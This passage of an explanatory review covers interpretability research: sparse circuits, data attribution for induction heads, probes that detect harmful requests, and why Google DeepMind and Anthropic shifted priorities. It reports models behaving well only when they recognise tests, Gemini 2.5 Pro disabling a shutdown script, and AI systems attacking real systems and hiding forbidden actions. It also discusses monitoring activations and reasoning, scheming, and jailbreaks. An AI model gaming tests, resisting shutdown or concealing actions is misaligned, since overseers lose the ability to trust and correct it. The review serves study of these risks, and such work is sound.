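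Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, only the first rule worked. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it must have mostly used the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs met the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

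Some nodes also changed roles. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model. So a circuit can be small, accurate and easy to explain but still describe something the model doesn't do.

Drori's results count against the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, while OpenAI's researchers set them to their average values. Drori accepts that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuits would also have been larger, with around 100 nodes for the "he" and "she" task. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because it predicted new mistakes in the complete model. A commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter search that would remove random or deliberately damaging subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit would fail if it depended on switching off one exact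 combination.

### Explaining single weights

In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from the weights, whereas pruning starts from a task. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark".

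To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Each time they calculated

*share recovered = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)*

A good rule recovers most of the loss where it applies and little elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of only 0.002, the rule recovers 80%. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.009, those positions recover just 10%. The rule would pass, since the researchers required at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the second. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all tokens. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights whose rules passed reliably on new text:

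| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity made single weights about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but most weights still had none. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does or how it works with other weights, so a full list of rules would still not be a circuit.

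### Choosing training text by its effect on a head

Sparse training makes circuits easier to read, but it doesn't determine which ones form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a way to find the training examples that contribute most to a chosen part of a model. It adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would change if one example had counted slightly more. For an attention head,

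*influence = −(gradient of the example's loss) · (inverse curvature of the loss) · (gradient of the head's score)*

The first two terms estimate how training on the example changes the head's weights, and the last gives how that change affects the head's score. An example has positive influence if learning from it raises the score. For induction heads, the score can be the prefix-matching score.

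The researchers tested these estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They either ignored or repeated the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, around the time the heads formed. Everything else followed the original training run, including the order of the data. Ignoring the examples delayed or weakened induction heads and previous-token heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random examples had almost no effect.

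The random control shows that the choice of examples matters, not just their number, but it can't show whether the influence calculation is better than a simple search for repetitive text. The top examples included code, LaTeX, lists of database entries and meaningless repeated strings, which fits earlier evidence that induction heads need repetition to form.

In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. This supports the idea that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but the researchers acknowledge that repetitive text could also have affected it in other ways.

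They then took the 2,000 most influential examples for the smallest model and had a language model identify their patterns and write programs that generated new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in all four sizes of model. In the largest, patterns from the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, while patterns from the largest model itself raised it by only 2.6%. Researchers may therefore be able to choose text with a small model and use it to train a larger one, at least over this roughly elevenfold range of sizes.

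The researchers measured these gains soon after adding the text, when the heads were still developing. In the experiments with real examples, models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had removed the influential text or repeated it. The method therefore affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed. The researchers also traced influential examples in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain those models to check the results because it would have cost too much.

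### An early portion of 1.2 billion tokens

In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested whether forming a circuit early has lasting benefits. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, using the same starting weights, settings and mixture of subjects. The only difference was that one model saw 1.2 billion selected tokens first, while the other saw them scattered through its training.

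To select the text, the researchers trained a separate model with 350 million parameters. They used mechanistic data attribution to score examples for two steps of the induction circuit: *binding*, which previous-token heads perform, and *matching*, which induction heads perform. The first 40% of the selected text scored highly for both steps, and the remaining 60% scored highly for matching alone.

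After 100 billion tokens, the model with the selected start had a perplexity of 12.503, compared with 12.558 for the other. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better. The difference is only 0.4%, but it was the same size at 75 billion tokens, so it wasn't shrinking late in training. The model with the selected start also did slightly better in all six subject areas.

The researchers noted that it had passed the other model's final score after 82 billion tokens. This comparison overstates the benefit. Both models were improving very slowly by then, partly because their learning rates were falling on a schedule set for 100 billion tokens. A run planned to end at 82 billion would have lowered its learning rate sooner and might have scored better at that point.

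Several shorter experiments tested parts of the method:

| Comparison | Parameters | Tokens | Runs of each kind | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected text first or ordinary order | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 3 | 1.0% to 1.6% |
| Text scored while the circuit was forming or after it had formed | 1.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 1 | 2.6% |
| Text for both steps first or all selected text mixed together | 160 million | 2.5 billion | 1 | 0.2% |

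The three runs with different starting weights make it less likely that the early benefit was luck. The comparison of scoring times suggests that scores from a model partway through learning a circuit identify useful text better than scores from a model that has already learned it. The effect of order within the selected text is too small to trust from one run of each kind, and the chosen order did slightly worse on web text.

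Both long runs used the same text, so better data overall can't explain the difference between them. But the study did not compare its selection with an early portion chosen by a simpler rule, such as repetitiveness or difficulty. The benefit might come from starting with highly structured text, regardless of how that text affects the induction circuit. The study also included only one long run of each kind.

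The selected text made matching develop sooner, but the other model caught up. In a test of 272 natural examples, neither model had any failures due to a missing circuit after 1.2 billion tokens. The researchers also measured an advantage in matching early in training, which had disappeared by 100 billion tokens. If the early circuit caused the lasting benefit, it probably did so by helping the model learn other things.

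The researchers could not fix the circuit's location either. None of the leading matching heads after 300 million tokens was among the top eight at the end of training.

Another experiment in the study appears to support the idea that an early circuit helps later learning, but its reported losses contain an unexplained pattern. Chen and colleagues trained two models with about 350 million parameters and reported nine pairs of losses to six decimal places. In every pair, the last three digits are identical, as in 6.025372 and 5.995372. Two separately trained models would almost never produce this by chance. The perplexities from the 100-billion-token runs don't show this pattern, but an error in one table is a reason to repeat the whole study independently.

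### Choosing a target before training

Researchers can use these methods to promote a circuit only if they already know what to look for. Data attribution requires a score that rises as the circuit forms, and a model in which someone has located the relevant parts. Researchers have both for induction heads but neither for a circuit that nobody has identified, so they can't use data attribution to encourage, prevent or notice such a circuit.

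Researchers can train a sparse model without choosing a behavior to study, but they have to choose one before searching for its circuit. Gao and colleagues could write clear tests for closing a quotation mark because Python has strict rules. Testing for deception is harder because researchers would need examples in which they knew whether the model was being deceptive. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum post that announced the OpenAI paper (2025), asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and one attention head.

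Features from sparse autoencoders could provide more targets, because researchers can find them without first choosing a task. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* includes early examples of tracing such features to training text. Researchers would still have to decide which of a large model's millions of features to trace, and a feature is only one part of a circuit.

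## Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from complete reverse engineering

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to explain whole models by working out their parts, but both have since given that aim a lower priority. Google DeepMind, whose researchers analysed Chinchilla, announced its change of direction in December 2025. Anthropic, whose researchers built the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced its own in December 2026.

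Some of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's reasons concern whether complete reverse engineering can work at all, and others concern whether it will work soon enough to help with the problems developers face now. A team can change its priorities because of timing alone, so the change is not by itself evidence that complete reverse engineering is impossible.

### Detecting harmful requests with sparse autoencoders

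Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The researchers could measure how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations, but they didn't know how much accuracy they needed, so they looked for a practical task on which the autoencoders' features ought to beat simpler methods.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's request from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The simple method was a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for every number in the activation:

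*score = weight 1 × number 1 + weight 2 × number 2 + …*

The alternative applied the same formula to only a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected this to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has many weights to adjust, so it could pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, while a few readable features should capture the idea of harm.

To make the task difficult, they added jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless tasks, for example by asking only for its word count. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

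Classifiers were scored by the probability that they rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

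Part of the reason may be that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had lost information that was useful mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, it scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on new prompts similar to the training examples, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Its score of about 0.95 on the unfamiliar prompts means it ranked one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the original probe.

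But the autoencoder had helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues used its features to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed such giveaways before the final test. Otherwise the probe would probably have learned them. They also became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should outperform the probe, because "harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of concepts that the model doesn't represent as a unit.

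Other groups' results made the failure harder to dismiss. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on autoencoder features rarely beat simple ones across a wide range of datasets, and that simple methods could also find flaws in the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the same test can't be run on them because their true features are unknown.

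The harmful-intent test involved detecting a concept rather than explaining a computation, so it provides little direct evidence about circuits. But a circuit built from features can include only what the features capture. Smith and colleagues also lowered their expectations for transcoders, and the team gave less priority to research on improving autoencoders.

### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable payoffs

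In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team recommended starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measuring progress with a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

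The post's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers calculated

*test-awareness vector = activation on a prompt about being tested − activation on a prompt about talking to a real user*

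and subtracted the vector from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts, and nobody had to find the circuit behind the behaviour. Google DeepMind noted one possible confounder. The vector might itself contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause some of the bad behaviour, though the team doubted that this had happened.

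The post gave several reasons to doubt that complete reverse engineering is feasible. Features may be in superposition across layers as well as within them. Feature dictionaries leave substantial errors, and there is no sign that these will disappear, although larger dictionaries capture some concepts that smaller ones missed. Backup components distort experiments that remove or patch components, as they did in GPT-2 small. Models built to be readable, such as weight-sparse ones, are still too expensive at frontier scale. Behaviour has also become more complicated, because an AI agent may act over many turns, call other software and sample each token partly at random.

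These are failures of current methods, and the team wrote that it could not rule out success with more time and investment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had sounded more pessimistic three months earlier in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

The team also felt some urgency, because it thought there was a substantial chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two to five years, and it particularly valued work that would be useful by then. But it would have wanted frequent, measurable results even if it had expected AGI to take 20 years, because it had spent months of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction scores without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. It proposed judging ambitious projects, too, by what they make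 possible instead of by how small their errors are.

The team also learned from proxy tasks when its old tools were useful. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but did worse than simple probes and vectors when researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

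Some investigations didn't require looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

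### Anthropic's turn to monitoring and investigation

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the thoughts that drive its behaviour. A year later, Anthropic cited doubts about whether models do this as one reason for its own change of direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to fully understand models by decomposing them into interpretable components and explaining how those components interact. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

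Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argued that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

Another reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find out and publicly explain what had caused such incidents. Interpretability can help because these investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted. The team also wanted to anticipate how training would affect the alignment of future models.

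These reasons are about urgency and would apply even if complete decomposition were certain to succeed in ten years, because someone investigating last month's incident has to use the tools that exist now. Anthropic also knew about the technical obstacles from its work on attribution graphs, but it did not stop bottom-up work altogether. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues were still working toward reading a network like a computer program, using a single-layer transformer.

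### The Jacobian lens

One of the team's newer tools is the *Jacobian lens*, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to put neurons' outputs into words. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to read the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, one for each pairing of a number in the activation with a number in a later result. Averaging these tables over many text positions gives one fixed linear map for each layer. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the lens might show "Texas" in a middle layer before the model answers "Austin". Researchers can use these maps to look for concepts throughout a long answer without choosing a task or building a separate graph for each token. But the word "Texas" would not show which parts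 of the model produced it or whether the model used it to reach "Austin". A circuit can show those steps, including ones that correspond to no word. The lens can also return spurious words, partly because some text positions contribute very noisy gradients. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and which revealed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

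### The case for explaining models from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott had already argued that complete reverse engineering was a mistake. They pointed out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. In a complex system, huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections, so studying the parts separately may reveal little about the whole. As evidence that AI models are like this, they noted that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

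They also argued that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured everything the model did, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. Chinchilla's correct letter heads fit this argument, since the simple description of them failed when the researchers changed the answer labels.

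The compression argument is a convincing reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain a whole frontier model. It is a weaker reason to doubt a very long explanation that people consult one part at a time, as programmers do with software too large to remember. The comparison with weather also has limits, because researchers can read every weight in a network and repeat a run exactly, but they can't measure or rerun the atmosphere that way. Some networks also have short explanations. A little trigonometry explained almost everything that Nanda and colleagues' network did to add numbers, although most of what a language model does is unlikely to be so regular.

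Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended *representation engineering*, which involves looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthening or suppressing those patterns. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had hoped in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reinterpreted his analogy to fit their approach, replying that an MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are associated with a task but doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

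The vector that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the claim that researchers can usefully control a model without knowing its circuits. But top-down methods also simplify the model. A single pattern for honesty could miss an unusual kind of dishonesty, so the argument about rare cases counts against top-down methods as well as circuit analysis.

### The case for continuing

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, OpenAI's Leo Gao, writing in a personal capacity, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the results can be misleading. A debugger that shows what is happening inside the program can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The difference would matter most if a model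 were scheming, because its behaviour might look the same as an honest model's.

Gao also argued that understanding is more likely to remain useful when models change. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they have little idea when it will stop working. Subtracting a test-awareness vector, for example, might fail on a later model that represents tests differently, and developers couldn't predict that failure from the earlier success.

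Gao answered the complaint that ambitious work lacks measurable goals by proposing tests of explanations. One was to replace a feature's activations with the values its explanation predicts, as Tigges and colleagues later did with neurons. Gao wrote that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means the field is far from its goal.

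Gao cited smaller circuits as evidence of progress. OpenAI's weight-sparse models could do tasks about as complex as identifying indirect objects with about six neurons and attention channels, whereas the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small used whole attention heads, with 64 channels each. Gao accepted that the comparison is harder to make because OpenAI's models were trained to be readable. The next goal would be a readable equivalent of GPT-1, whose recurring patterns might help researchers build a readable GPT-2. Gao conceded that full understanding might not be possible.

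Optimism has also grown at Goodfire, where Cammarata now thinks the field's outlook may be far better than many had feared. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

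One commenter on Gao's post argued that practical methods may become less effective with use. If developers train a model to reduce a warning signal they have detected inside it, the signal may become undetectable while the underlying problem remains. A mechanistic explanation might let them correct the cause instead.

Another commenter questioned what full understanding could mean, since no person can hold every detail of a large model in mind. Someone with enough time could look up only the details relevant to one question, but they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Backup heads and negative heads make this difficult. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because many of its methods seemed more likely to work on AI systems very different from today's.
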